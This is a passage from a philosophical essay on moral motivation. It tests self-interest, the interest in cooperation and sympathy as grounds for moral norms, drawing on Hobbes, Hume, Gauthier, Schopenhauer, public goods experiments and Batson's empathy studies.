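Breakey's evidence about motives has a different weakness, since much of it is what philosophers and cultures have said about why people act morally, which may be wrong. He replies that we need good evidence before we dismiss what people report about themselves, and that psychologists do test whether feelings such as empathy affect conduct. But such tests can show that several motives influence conduct without showing that each person has one motive behind all her duties. According to moral foundations theory, one of three empirical approaches that Alfano examines, people respond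 to five or six concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty and authority. If this is right, the same woman might return a wallet out of fairness and nurse a sick neighbour out of care.

Breakey mainly criticises theories that make one motive essential to morality, as he thinks those of Hobbes, Hume and Kant do. A reader who recognises reverence for the moral law from her own experience has only weak support for Kant's theory if her neighbours are just as honest from sympathy or a sense of honour. Showing that everyone has a certain motive and that it could produce moral conduct doesn't show that it is essential, because it may play no part in some people's moral lives. Breakey prefers theories on which morality has a social function, such as promoting cooperation. On these theories, every society needs much the same core norms and can support them with whatever motives its members have.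 He doesn't claim to have refuted the other theories, whose defenders can still say that only their preferred motive is justified.

This argument is weaker against Lumer's thesis than against Kant's or Hume's theory, because the thesis allows several motives and concerns what can justify norms. A man who returns wallets as a matter of honour may also feel some sympathy for their owners. A justification can be based on that sympathy even if the sympathy never determines what he does.

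But pluralism also suggests that a norm can be grounded without a shared motive. Honour could give one person a reason to accept it, faith another, and self-interest a third. Breakey compares moral motive pluralism with John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with irreconcilable worldviews endorse the same constitutional principles. This kind of agreement may be enough for an ordinary lost wallet. It works less well when the owner is rich, because the sympathetic finder might then favour an exception that the respectful finder rejects. Lumer requires subject universality to settle such disagreements. If Breakey is right, the search for a single privileged motive looks misguided, but perhaps only some motives can settle disputes about norms.

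### Guilt, indignation, pride and devotion

Guilt usually depends on the judgement that one has done wrong, but it can outlast that judgement. A woman whose parents made her hand in every coin she found may feel guilty about keeping one, even though she now thinks the rule silly. Her guilt may have come from a judgement she has since given up. Or her parents may have scolded her before she was old enough to make moral judgements, in which case her guilt never depended on one and is closer to a fear of punishment.

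Lumer counts indignation as a moral motive because a moral judgement causes it. It is easy to confuse with other kinds of anger. Suppose the woman sees a man pocket the wallet and makes him give it back. If she is angry because the owner is her friend, her motive is affection, and if she is angry because she feels for the owner, it is sympathy. If she is indignant, she would be angry at the theft even if she disliked the owner, but she would stop being indignant if she decided that finders may keep what they find.

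Pride in being a decent person is also a moral motive. Lumer's examples of moral motives include pride and self-respect from living up to one's own moral ideals, and a person has to judge what decency requires before she can be proud of meeting the requirement. This kind of pride motivates her even when nobody else would find out what she did, because she would know. If she only wants to be known as decent, she needs other people to see what she does, and her motive belongs with the wish for social rewards.

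Religious devotion has no single place in Lumer's scheme. A believer may fear divine punishment, love God, identify with her congregation or judge that God's commands settle what is right, and each of these motives belongs to a different group. Breakey imagines two people, Bob and Cathy, who both love everyone. Bob's love moves him to act morally. Cathy loves her neighbours because she believes that God commands it, so for her love is a duty and devotion is the motive behind it. The wallet case also changes if the finder believes that God sees everything, because she will never expect to go undetected. Devotion can also support norms that sympathy doesn't, since, as Denham points out, feeling for other people won't move anyone to keep kosher.

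### Mixed motives

Most finders probably have more than one motive, so Lumer looks for the dominant one. For him, an act can be altruistic even if the agent also wants something for himself, as long as the other person's good is the most important goal. But someone who pays his taxes because he has to is not an altruist just because he is slightly pleased that some of the money goes to the needy.

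One way to look for the dominant motive is to imagine removing the motives one at a time. Suppose someone returns a wallet he found because he feels for the owner, wants to think of himself as decent and fears that a neighbour saw him. If he would have kept the wallet without that fear, the fear made the difference. But the method does not show which motive was dominant if each was enough on its own, since removing any one would change nothing. Nor does it show this if he needed all three, since he would then have kept the wallet whichever one was removed.

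Motives can also weaken each other. Batson and his co-authors report that people paid to help may come to think that they help for the money, and may stop helping when the payments end. Sympathy can work against principle, as when a charity coordinator keeps an ineffective volunteer out of compassion, even though this harms the people the charity serves.

They recommend combining sympathy or concern for a group with appeals to principle, so that the feeling motivates people and the principle corrects its partiality. Their main example is people who rescued Jews in Nazi Europe. On their reading of data collected by Samuel and Pearl Oliner, many rescuers first helped particular people, often ones they already knew, and later became concerned about justice for others as well. This pattern fits the idea that sympathy led to the wider concern, but it doesn't rule out that the rescuers cared about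 justice from the start.

Lumer proposes a similar combination in the volume edited by Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri. He relies on both social norms and people's sense of their own moral worth to strengthen weak sympathy. The finder's sympathy might give her a reason to want the norm, while her pride in being decent gets her to walk to the owner's house in the rain. Her pride can strengthen her sympathy only if she takes pride in the conduct she favours out of sympathy. If she prided herself on never helping outsiders, her pride would strengthen a norm that sympathy gives her no reason to want.

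## Testing self-interest and the interest in cooperation

The finder who returns a wallet only because he fears the neighbours has no interest in cooperation. He fears a punishment that exists only because others already enforce the norm. If the town gave up the norm, he would have nothing to fear and could keep the 200 euros, so his fear is, if anything, a reason to want the norm gone.

### A swap by post

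Ana keeps bees and Ben makes pots. They live in different towns and agree to swap honey for pots by post. Each values their own parcel at 10 euros and the other's at 20. They have to post the parcels on the same day, so neither can wait to see what the other does. The table shows the value in euros of what each ends up with, Ana's first.

| | Ben sends the pots | Ben keeps the pots |
|---|---|---|
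| Ana sends the honey | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| Ana keeps the honey | 30, 0 | 10, 10 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana is 10 euros better off if she keeps her honey. She gets 30 instead of 20 if he sends the pots, and 10 instead of 0 if he doesn't. Ben can reason the same way, and if both do, they end up with 10 each when they could have had 20 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that everyone who swaps by post is deciding whether to adopt a norm of sending what they promised. If people keep the norm, Ana gets 20 euros from each swap instead of 10. That gives her a reason to agree even if she sees nothing wrong with cheating, and learning more about the trade is unlikely to remove that reason. But once the others keep the norm, she can still make an extra 10 euros by keeping her honey, and one missing jar won't destroy the trade.

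The traders could make up the difference with a fine. If they catch four cheats out of five and fine each of them 15 euros, cheating costs 12 euros on average and brings in 10. Ana has a reason to vote for this fine, even though it applies to her too, if her share of the running costs is less than the 10 euros per swap she gains from honest trade. Fear of the fine then keeps her honest, but her interest in cooperation justifies having it.

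### The Foole and the knave

No scheme catches every cheat, so cheating will sometimes be in a person's interest. *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), contains the classic discussion of such cases. Hobbes first states that people must perform their covenants. A character he calls the Foole accepts that breaking a covenant is called injustice, but asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable. The Foole argues that everyone is responsible for his own good, and that a breach might bring a man so much that he need no longer care about other people's blame or power. His example is seizing a kingdom.

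Hobbes considers only cases where the other party has already performed or where some power can enforce the covenant. He argues first that a lucky outcome doesn't make an act reasonable if the act foreseeably tends to a man's destruction, and second that nobody can survive in a state of war without allies. By breaking his covenant, a man declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Others will let him into their society, or keep him there, only by mistake, and he cannot reasonably count on their mistakes.

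This is a good reply if others are likely to find the Foole out. But he can keep his opinions to himself, and some of the mistakes other people make are easy to predict. If parcels often go missing and Ben is about to emigrate, Ana has good reason to expect him to blame the post. Even a small risk of destruction can outweigh a large gain, but Ana risks losing only a few customers.

Hobbes doesn't rely on this argument alone. Earlier in the chapter he says there must be a power that compels people to keep their covenants through fear of a punishment greater than the benefit they expect from breaking them. He also describes a man who scorns to owe his contentment to fraud. Such a man presumably wouldn't need the threat, but Hobbes thinks this nobleness is rare.

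A century later, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a "sensible knave", who is harder to answer than the Foole. The knave agrees that no society could survive without respect for property, and he generally behaves honestly. He cheats only when it would add considerably to his fortune and do little damage to society. He thinks that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, and that the wisest man follows the rule but takes advantage of the exceptions.

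Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. He still argues that knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation and in secret give in to some tempting opportunity and lose their reputation for good. This appeals to self-interest, and it should worry any knave who overestimates his self-control. Hume adds that honest people loathe treachery and need a clear conscience to be happy. The knave lacks these feelings. In people who have them, they may come from a judgement that cheating is wrong or from sympathy with the victim, and neither is an interest in cooperation.

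The knave still has a reason to want the norm, because he lives off other people's honesty. He would most like a norm that binds everyone except him, but nobody else has a reason to agree to that. If he must choose between a norm that binds him too and no norm at all, he does better with the norm. But he has no reason to keep it when he can safely break it. Peter Schaber claims that whatever justifies a principle is already the reason for following it, so he would have to say that nobody has yet fully justified the norm to the knave. That seems right, since grounding a norm means giving people a reason to keep it as well as to adopt it.

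### Gauthier's reply

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to supply the missing reason by defending morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. Such a defence would be worth having, Margaret Moore explains, because nobody finds it puzzling that people act from self-interest. If moral rules further our interests, it is easy to explain why we would follow them. The obstacle is that economists usually identify rationality with getting as much as possible for oneself, and the swap by post shows how two people who try to do that can both end up worse off.

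Gauthier gets round the obstacle by comparing dispositions instead of single acts. A conditional cooperator, whom he calls a constrained maximiser, cooperates only with people she takes to be disposed to cooperate too. An exploiter, or straightforward maximiser, cheats whenever cheating benefits her. Gauthier assumes that people can partly see each other's dispositions, so cooperators get chances to cooperate with one another that exploiters miss when others recognise them. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009) states the conclusion that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme even where another course of action would benefit the agent more.

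One can work out the conditions. Let someone who exploits a cooperator get 1 and the cooperator he exploits get 0. Two people who cooperate get u″ each, and two people who don't cooperate get u′ each, where u′ is less than u″ and both lie between 0 and 1. The result depends on three probabilities:

- *r* is the probability that a person one meets is a conditional cooperator.
- *p* is the probability that two conditional cooperators who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
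- *q* is the probability that a conditional cooperator who meets an exploiter fails to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.

In all other encounters both people get u′. A conditional cooperator therefore starts from u′. With probability *rp* she gains a further u″ − u′, and with probability (1 − *r*)*q* she loses the u′ she would otherwise have had. On average she gets

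u′ + *rp*(u″ − u′) − (1 − *r*)*q*u′.

An exploiter also starts from u′. He gains 1 − u′ if he meets a cooperator and takes her in, so on average he gets

u′ + *rq*(1 − u′).

The cooperator does better if *rp*(u″ − u′) is greater than *rq*(1 − u′) + (1 − *r*)*q*u′. Dividing both sides by *rq*(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − *r*)u′/(*r*(u″ − u′)).

The first term on the right compares what an exploiter gains from a victim with what two cooperators gain from each other. The second represents the cooperators' losses to exploiters and grows as exploiters become more common.

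Ana's swap fits this scheme if we divide the euros by 30, which makes u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3. Suppose half the traders are conditional cooperators, so *r* = 1/2. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so *p*/*q* must exceed 3. This means cooperators must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall victim to an exploiter they meet. The next table converts the averages back into euros, with *p* fixed at 0.6.

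| *q* | *p*/*q* | Conditional cooperator's average | Exploiter's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 12.50 | 11.00 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 11.50 | 13.00 |

The ratio has to be above 11 if only one trader in ten is a conditional cooperator, and still has to be above 2 if nearly all are. So on this argument, people have much less reason to be the first honest traders in a dishonest market than to stay honest in an honest one.

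Since u″ is less than 1, the first term is always greater than 1, so *p* must be greater than *q* whatever the payoffs. Cooperators who can't tell the two sorts of people apart will not meet this condition. Ana knows almost nothing about a stranger who writes to her from another town, and a skilled liar could fool her even if they met. She could ask other traders about him or insist on references, which gives cooperators a reason to share what they know. But whether the condition holds in a given market is an empirical question, and Gauthier's argument does not guarantee that it always will.

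The comparison includes only two dispositions, so it also leaves out the knave. Ana might be disposed to cooperate except when she is certain that nobody will find out. If other people can't distinguish this from ordinary conditional cooperation, she gets everything the cooperators get and a little more. Gauthier's argument works only if people with this disposition reveal it often enough to lose more than they gain from the exceptions. This may be true of some people, but the most sensible knaves are the best at hiding their disposition.

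Even if honesty is the best disposition to have, it may not always be rational to act on it. Gauthier thinks that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. But if an eccentric millionaire gave a fortune to anyone who became disposed to bet five euros on the slowest horse in every race, it might be rational to acquire this disposition, even though every bet would be foolish. Ana's honesty towards a man who could never have found her out may be foolish in the same way if her own interest is all that counts. Gauthier can reply that she gets the benefits only if she is disposed to be honest, and that somebody who reconsiders each time isn't. This explains why she might do well to stop calculating, but it doesn't show that a calculation would favour honesty.

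Gauthier also wants people to follow fair terms, meaning terms that rational people would have agreed to from a fair starting point. Ana's interest in other traders' trust gives her a reason to keep whatever terms they expect her to keep. If the other traders all expect poor customers to accept smaller jars, she can send those customers smaller jars without losing anyone's trust.

### Experiments with public goods

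Economists study the same conflict in the laboratory with public goods games, in which players choose how much to pay into a common fund. Each token a player pays in returns more than one token to the group as a whole, but less than one to that player.

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran such a game with 112 students in Zurich, who played in anonymous groups of four. In each period every player received 20 tokens, and each token paid in earned each of the four members 0.4 tokens. If all four paid in everything, each ended up with 32 tokens, and if nobody paid in anything, each kept 20. A player who paid in nothing while the other three paid in everything got 44, and a player who was the only one to pay in, and paid in everything, got 8. On Gauthier's scale from 0 to 1, these payoffs are the same as those of Ana's swap, though with four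 players instead of two.

Everyone played ten periods with punishment and ten without. When punishment was available, players saw what each of the others had paid in and could then assign them punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the period by 10 per cent. Assigning points to a player cost the punisher between 1 token for one point and 30 tokens for ten. "Partners" stayed in the same group for all ten periods, while "strangers" changed groups at random after every period. The table shows the average payments, out of a maximum of 20 tokens.

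| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final period | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final period with punishment, 82.5 per cent of the partners paid in everything they had, whereas 53 per cent of the same people paid in nothing in the final period without it. Payments jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended, which suggests that people paid in largely because they feared punishment. They had reason to fear it, since partners who paid in 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average lost roughly two thirds of their earnings for the period.

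A purely selfish player would never punish in this game, because punishing costs tokens and, among strangers, almost never benefits the punisher. The experimenters listed the partners' payments in a random order so that nobody could build up a reputation. In an earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) attribute the punishments to anger and compare them with fights in American petrol queues in 1979, when drivers attacked people who pushed in and one driver shot a man dead. The interest in cooperation gave every player a reason to want enforcement, but other motives apparently led people to enforce. Hobbes's sovereign avoids this difficulty only if somebody gives the officials a self-interested reason to do their job.

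The players also had to pay for the punishments. In the Zurich experiment, groups with punishment at first earned less than groups without it. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth period onwards, and strangers only in the last two periods. By the final period, the gains were about 20 per cent for partners and 10 per cent for strangers.

A much larger experiment had less favourable results. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They ran each version of the game with and without punishment. They measured success on a scale from 0, what a group earns if nobody pays in anything, to 1, what it earns if everybody pays in everything.

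In the first wave of 320 conditions, punishment raised average payments from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but lowered the groups' score from 0.71 to 0.63. A second wave, which tested each new condition several times, found a smaller fall, from 0.72 to 0.68, only just small enough to be due to chance. The effect varied widely between games. Punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in one second-wave setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of punishment's effect. So Ana's reason to want honest trade is not automatically a reason to want every trader to police the others. She has to compare the whole scheme, including its costs, with the alternatives.

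Part of the cost comes from free riders who, in some places, punish those who pay in the most. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in Southern Europe, where earlier work had found a lot of this kind of punishment. The experiments confirmed that it undermined cooperation in the standard game. But when the group's result depended on the smallest payment anyone made, punishment still worked well, perhaps because a free rider in that game gains little from others' generosity.

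Differences between countries also appear outside public goods games. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* compared Americans and Indians in a two-player game in which one player could steal from the other. Americans hardly ever punished a partner who had stolen nothing, while Indians did so about ten times as often. Such comparisons don't show why the countries differ. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that low cooperation may result from antisocial punishment rather than cause it.

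People can learn to punish together. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had successive groups of ten students play a game in which punishment was more effective the more players joined in. When each group passed on written advice or some of its members to the next, successive groups got better at punishing defectors together. Punishment of this kind fits Hobbes's idea of a common power better than lone acts of revenge do. But a group that is good at punishing can enforce any norm. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the example of cultures that punish people for violating norms of sexual purity. Such punishments don't show that the people who fear them have any interest in the norm.

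### Those outside the bargain

All the players in these games had something to contribute and, in the games with punishment, could retaliate. Some people who need the protection of moral norms can do neither. If Ana gains no more from cooperating with someone than from not cooperating, u″ is no greater than u′, and no values of *p*, *q* and *r* will make cooperation in her interest.

Hume saw this consequence and accepted it. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing that we wanted. He adds that this is plainly our situation with animals.

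Future people are a different case, since many of them will be as clever and strong as we are. We can poison their water, but they can't harm or help us. Some people with the most severe disabilities will also never be able to trade or threaten. Deciding who belongs in this group takes care, because what people can contribute depends partly on what others have built. A man in a wheelchair can't work in an office that has only stairs, but it would be odd to exclude him from the bargain for that reason. Only what a party can offer or withhold counts in a bargain, so an AI system that could do both might have a place in it while a baby did not.

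Contractarians, who derive moral norms from an agreement, have several answers.

**Protection from harm.** Gauthier's proviso, which applies before any bargaining starts, forbids people to worsen others' situation except where necessary to avoid worsening their own. Lehning (1990) stresses in *Right Constraints?* that it doesn't forbid failing to better someone's situation. It would forbid Ana to take a disabled man's savings but allow her to leave him without care. It is also unclear why a self-interested person should observe the proviso towards somebody who can't resist. If it is meant to make later cooperation acceptable to both sides, it serves no purpose where no cooperation will follow.

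**Insurance.** Ana is healthy today, but she might have a stroke tomorrow or become frail with age. She therefore has a selfish reason to want a norm of caring for people who can no longer work. This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover people who have been severely disabled from birth, since Ana already knows that she isn't one of them. It doesn't cover animals either.

Parents can bargain on behalf of a disabled child, and pet owners on behalf of their dogs, but this protects only those whom some bargainer happens to love. It also relies on affection, which Lumer puts in a different group of motives. Gauthier cannot easily use this approach because, as Moore notes, he starts from agents who take no interest in one another's interests.

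Adults need the young to look after them later, and the young will need their own children in turn, so each generation has a reason to leave the next one well off. This reason is weakest when the harm comes late. Suppose a cheap waste dump will begin to leak in 300 years. The people who save money by building it will never need anything from the people who drink the contaminated water. The next generation could demand a safer dump for its children's sake, but those children won't be harmed either.

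Rawls imagines people choosing principles without knowing who they will be, and Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Their theories can include many more of the vulnerable. But someone who knows that he is strong and healthy needs a reason to care what he would have chosen if he hadn't known it. His interest in cooperation doesn't give him one, so these theories have to draw on some other motive, such as fairness or respect.

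Hume's answer was to leave the weak to our humanity, "our compassion and kindness". This fits Lumer's thesis, which does not rest morality on the interest in cooperation alone. But Hume's answer makes the protection of the weak depend on the feelings of the strong, who also decide which beings count as too weak for justice. In the same passage, Hume says that the Europeans' superiority over the Indians tempted them to see the Indians as like the imagined creatures, and that the Europeans then gave up all restraints of justice and "even of humanity".

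## Testing sympathy

Hume expected compassion to protect people too weak to bargain with us. He had already used sympathy much more broadly in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), to explain why people approve of conduct that benefits strangers. If he was right, people have a reason to want traders to be honest and promises to be reliable even when they have nothing to gain themselves.

### Hume and Schopenhauer on sympathy

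Hume first used "sympathy" for a process that can transmit any feeling. Someone sees a man's clenched teeth and forms the idea that he is angry. The idea becomes so vivid that she feels a fainter anger herself, which she still thinks of as his. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* points out that this awareness of the other person distinguishes sympathy from emotional contagion, as when people in a crowd pick up a mood without noticing where it came from. Hume later also used the word for benevolence towards someone who suffers. Only this later sense matches sympathy understood as an emotion felt on another's account, because one can share a man's anger without wishing him well.

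Self-interest can't explain why we approve of honesty in people we will never deal with. Hume says that the good of society "pleases only by sympathy" where neither our own interest nor our friends' is at stake. Sympathy gives people a reason to want a norm of promise-keeping, but in Hume's theory they keep their promises out of a sense of duty rather than sympathy. He says we would have no inclination to keep a promise if we thought that promises carried no obligation.

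Schopenhauer's *On the Basis of Morality* (1840) recognises egoism, malice and compassion as the three basic motives. Compassion can hold a person back from hurting others, from which Schopenhauer derives justice, and it can move a person to help, from which he derives loving-kindness. He imagines two young men, Caius and Titus, who have each decided to kill a rival in love and then give up the plan. Caius explains that his maxim could not have served as a universal law. Titus says that when he began to make the arrangements, he saw for the first time what was going to happen to his rival, and pitied him. Schopenhauer is sure that we will judge Titus the better man.

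Like Kant's shopkeepers, the two men illustrate a view about moral worth. They also differ in what they could say to a third man who is planning a murder and sees nothing wrong with it. Caius would first have to persuade him to accept a moral principle. Titus could describe what the knife will do to the victim, which might move the man if he has any pity.

Schopenhauer knew that compassion comes and goes. He therefore wanted people to adopt firm principles, so that they would act justly even when they felt no compassion. He compared compassion to a spring and these principles to a reservoir that stores its water.

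### Elaine and the electric shocks

Some people help only to end their own discomfort, and perhaps everyone does. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson calls this sort of view orthodox in Western thought and quotes La Rochefoucauld, who called even the most disinterested love "a kind of bargain". This possibility matters for grounding norms because a person who only wants to avoid the sight of suffering has as much reason to favour a norm of keeping sick people out of view as a norm of caring for them.

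Batson holds the empathy-altruism hypothesis that empathic emotion produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person one feels it for (Batson and Shaw, 1991, *Evidence for Altruism*). Batson uses "empathic concern" to mean sympathy.

He tested the hypothesis by varying how easily people could leave. Someone who only wants relief will leave if she can. Leaving doesn't help the sufferer, so someone who wants the sufferer to be better off will stay and help. *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981) reports two such experiments. In the first, 44 female students watched, on what they took to be a live video link, a young woman called Elaine who seemed to be getting very painful electric shocks. After two of the ten rounds, the experimenter asked each student whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place.

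Half of the students had agreed to watch only the first two rounds, so they could leave without taking Elaine's place. The others would have to watch all ten. To vary the students' sympathy, the experimenters told some that Elaine's interests and values were much like their own, and told the rest that hers were very different. The table shows the percentage who offered to take her place.

| | Elaine seems different (less sympathy) | Elaine seems similar (more sympathy) |
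|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18 | 91 |
| Hard to leave | 64 | 82 |

Students with less sympathy mostly helped only if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, as one would expect of people who want relief. Students with more sympathy helped whether or not they could leave. Each group had only 11 students.

The second experiment varied the students' feelings in another way. The experimenters gave each student a harmless capsule and told her that it would make her feel either warm and sensitive or uneasy. Students who blamed the capsule for their unease thought they felt mainly sympathy for Elaine. Those who attributed their warm feelings to the capsule thought that Elaine mainly distressed them. When leaving was easy, 83 per cent of the first group offered to help, but only 33 per cent of the second group did.

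Leaving the room may not end every unpleasant feeling, because a student might expect to feel guilty on the way home. Critics proposed several such egoistic explanations, and Batson designed further experiments to test them. Denham lists the main ones.

| Possible selfish reason for helping | What Batson changed |
|---|---|
| Credit from other people | Participants helped anonymously |
| Fear of feeling guilty | Participants had good excuses for not helping |
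| The victim's thanks or praise | Participants knew they would hear nothing afterwards |
| The pleasure of helping | Those who refused could expect an equally pleasant experience |

In each case, participants whom the experimenters had encouraged to feel for the victim still helped more. In *Against Empathy* (2011), the philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts that neither guilt nor reward alone explains the results, but he thinks the two together might. An experiment that removed both at once would be hard to design. Guilt usually depends on a moral judgement, so if it caused much of the helping, these experiments provide weaker evidence that sympathy can ground moral norms by moving people who doubt them.

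The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his co-authors proposed that Batson's methods made people see the victim as an extension of themselves. Prinz doesn't think this weakens Batson's case much, and Schopenhauer would have welcomed it, because he believed that compassion partly removes the barrier between people. But if the proposal is right, it would be harder to ground norms that protect strangers in sympathy, since most people see only a few others as extensions of themselves.

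Sympathy can also produce cooperation where self-interest can't. Denham cites an experiment in which people played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and knew that the other player had already defected. They could only lose by cooperating, and 5 per cent cooperated. When the experimenters first led players to feel empathy for the other person, 45 per cent did.

### Sheri Summers and the waiting list

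In each of these experiments, only one person needed help. Moral norms also have to cover cases where many people's needs conflict, and sympathy does much worse there.

In one of the two experiments in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Batson and his colleagues played participants an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness. She was on a charity's waiting list for treatment to make her life more comfortable. The researchers told some participants to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All of them could then move her into a group that would get help at once, though they knew that children with a stronger claim would have to wait longer as a result. One third of the objective listeners moved her up, compared with 73 per cent of those who had imagined her feelings.

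In the other experiment, participants who favoured the person they felt for agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair. Their sympathy therefore didn't depend on a judgement that they were doing right. A motive needs this independence to ground moral norms, but the same independence means that sympathy can lead people to act against a fair rule.

If another participant had heard an interview with a boy further up the list, that participant would probably have wanted the boy to go first, while the one who heard Sheri wanted her to go first. The two participants would value the same children differently, so their sympathy would lack subject universality and could not settle the dispute.

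Prinz cites other evidence of this kind. In a brain-imaging study, white and Chinese participants both responded more strongly to pain in members of their own group. Other studies found that people feel less for two identifiable victims than for one, and that jurors impose harsher sentences when victims show more emotion. Prinz argues that because people can feel only for individuals, they overlook harms that build up slowly or affect many people a little, such as environmental damage. Denham quotes Primo Levi, who observed that Anne Frank alone arouses more emotion than the countless others who suffered as she did.

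The psychologist Paul Bloom makes similar objections in a book also called *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out particular people here and now. He calls it "innumerate" because it favours the one over the many, and says it can lead to violence when people are angry on behalf of someone close to them.

Prinz and Bloom both define empathy as feeling what another person feels, and they prefer concern to it. Prinz gives the example of a drug addict who is euphoric after taking a dose. An empathetic friend would share the euphoria, whereas a concerned friend would worry about him. Sympathy is closer to this worry because it is an emotion about another's condition, so it might escape the objections to empathy. Prinz claims that concern depends less on similarity and closeness than empathy does.

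Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, reject that claim. They observe that we also feel more compassion and concern for people we know, for suffering that is close in time, and for a single person rather than an anonymous crowd. Batson's waiting-list experiment supports them, because the participants' feelings for Sheri included concern.

### Correcting sympathy by imagination

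Persson and Savulescu would rather correct empathy than do without it. They define it as imagining what another person feels, and point out that we can do this on purpose. Someone who hears that he will be in severe pain this evening pictures it at once and looks for a way to avoid it. If the pain is a year away, he hardly pictures it. But he can tell himself that it will be just as bad when it comes, and make himself imagine it in detail. He will then care more about it, though perhaps still less than about pain this evening.

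They think we can do the same for people who are far away or whose appearance repels us. For a large group, we can imagine any one member's suffering and remind ourselves that every other member's is just as real. They admit that this only reduces the bias, and that too much empathy can exhaust doctors and make them less able to help.

There is some evidence that sympathy for one person can extend to that person's group. In *Empathy and Attitudes*, Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997) found that people who felt empathy for a young woman with AIDS took a more favourable view of people with AIDS in general, and that people who felt empathy for a homeless man took a more favourable view of homeless people. But having a better opinion of a group is much less than being willing to give each of its members the same weight.

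The harder question for grounding norms is why anyone should make the effort. Persson and Savulescu say reason shows that a person's dirty clothes or deformed face doesn't make his suffering morally less bad. This is sound advice for people who already believe that everyone's suffering matters equally, but it won't help someone who asks why he should accept a norm of equal treatment, because it relies on a moral judgement he hasn't yet made. The comparison with future pain doesn't help him much either, because that pain will be his own.

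Prinz's alternative has the same weakness. He wants people to feel anger and guilt about types of action, such as theft or torture, and to think less about particular victims. These emotions may well extend to distant people better than sympathy does. But as Persson and Savulescu reply, parents can teach children to be outraged at people who work on Sundays. Outrage supports whatever norm a person has learned, so it can't help her decide which norms to have.

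### Two repairs

Vera and Karl own a dye works and have to discharge waste water into one of two streams. Using the east stream will give 40 villagers stomach cramps for a day, while using the west stream will do the same to 10. Vera's brother lives on the west stream and Karl's cousin lives on the east stream. The table gives made-up values for how much they mind.

| | East stream | West stream |
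|---|---|---|
| What each would mind if all the villagers were strangers | −4 | −1 |
| Vera's extra concern for her brother | 0 | −6 |
| Karl's extra concern for his cousin | −6 | 0 |
| Vera's total | −4 | −7 |
| Karl's total | −10 | −1 |

Vera prefers the east stream and Karl prefers the west stream, although they feel the same about strangers.

Hume noticed that sympathy varies with distance while our moral judgements do not. He says we admire the same qualities in China as in England, even though we feel less for people in China. He explains this by saying that we "fix on some steady and general points of view" when we judge. Vera would then set aside her tie to her brother and consider the villagers as someone without relatives there would. Karl would do the same, and both would choose the west stream.

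Hume's reason for this correction is that people would keep contradicting one another if each judged only from their own position. This is a better reason than the one Persson and Savulescu give, because someone who wants to settle disputes can accept it without first believing in equality. Hume's reason also fits the function condition.

However, people can correct their judgements without changing what they feel. Hume admits that the heart doesn't always follow these general notions. Prinz calls the general point of view "bad psychology" because we rarely adopt it, and he thinks empathy is probably the greatest obstacle to doing so. If Vera agrees that the west stream would do less harm but still can't bear to make her brother ill, correcting her judgement has given her a standard she shares with others but not much of a motive to follow it.

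Vera also can't use sympathy itself to judge whether she feels too much or too little. In *Moral Sentimentalism and the Normativity of Empathy*, Pauer-Studer (2015) makes this objection to the philosopher Michael Slote, who bases moral approval on empathy with people who are empathetic. She argues that empathy can't be the standard for judging whether empathy is appropriate. She thinks Hume does better because he gives people guidelines for correcting their feelings. But those guidelines need a justification, which for Hume has to come from the wish to agree with others.

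In the volume edited by Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri, Lumer proposes to base morality on the sympathy that arises when people consider how their own acts affect others. He leaves people's other feelings as they are but excludes some of them from the basis of morality, such as the sympathy that comes from direct contact. In *Prioritarian Welfare Functions* (2005), he describes the relevant feeling as an anonymous or universal sympathy with people we don't know well, which is the first row of the table. The restriction doesn't assume that partiality is wrong. Vera may go on caring more about her brother, but her extra concern can't help justify a norm to Karl, who doesn't share it.

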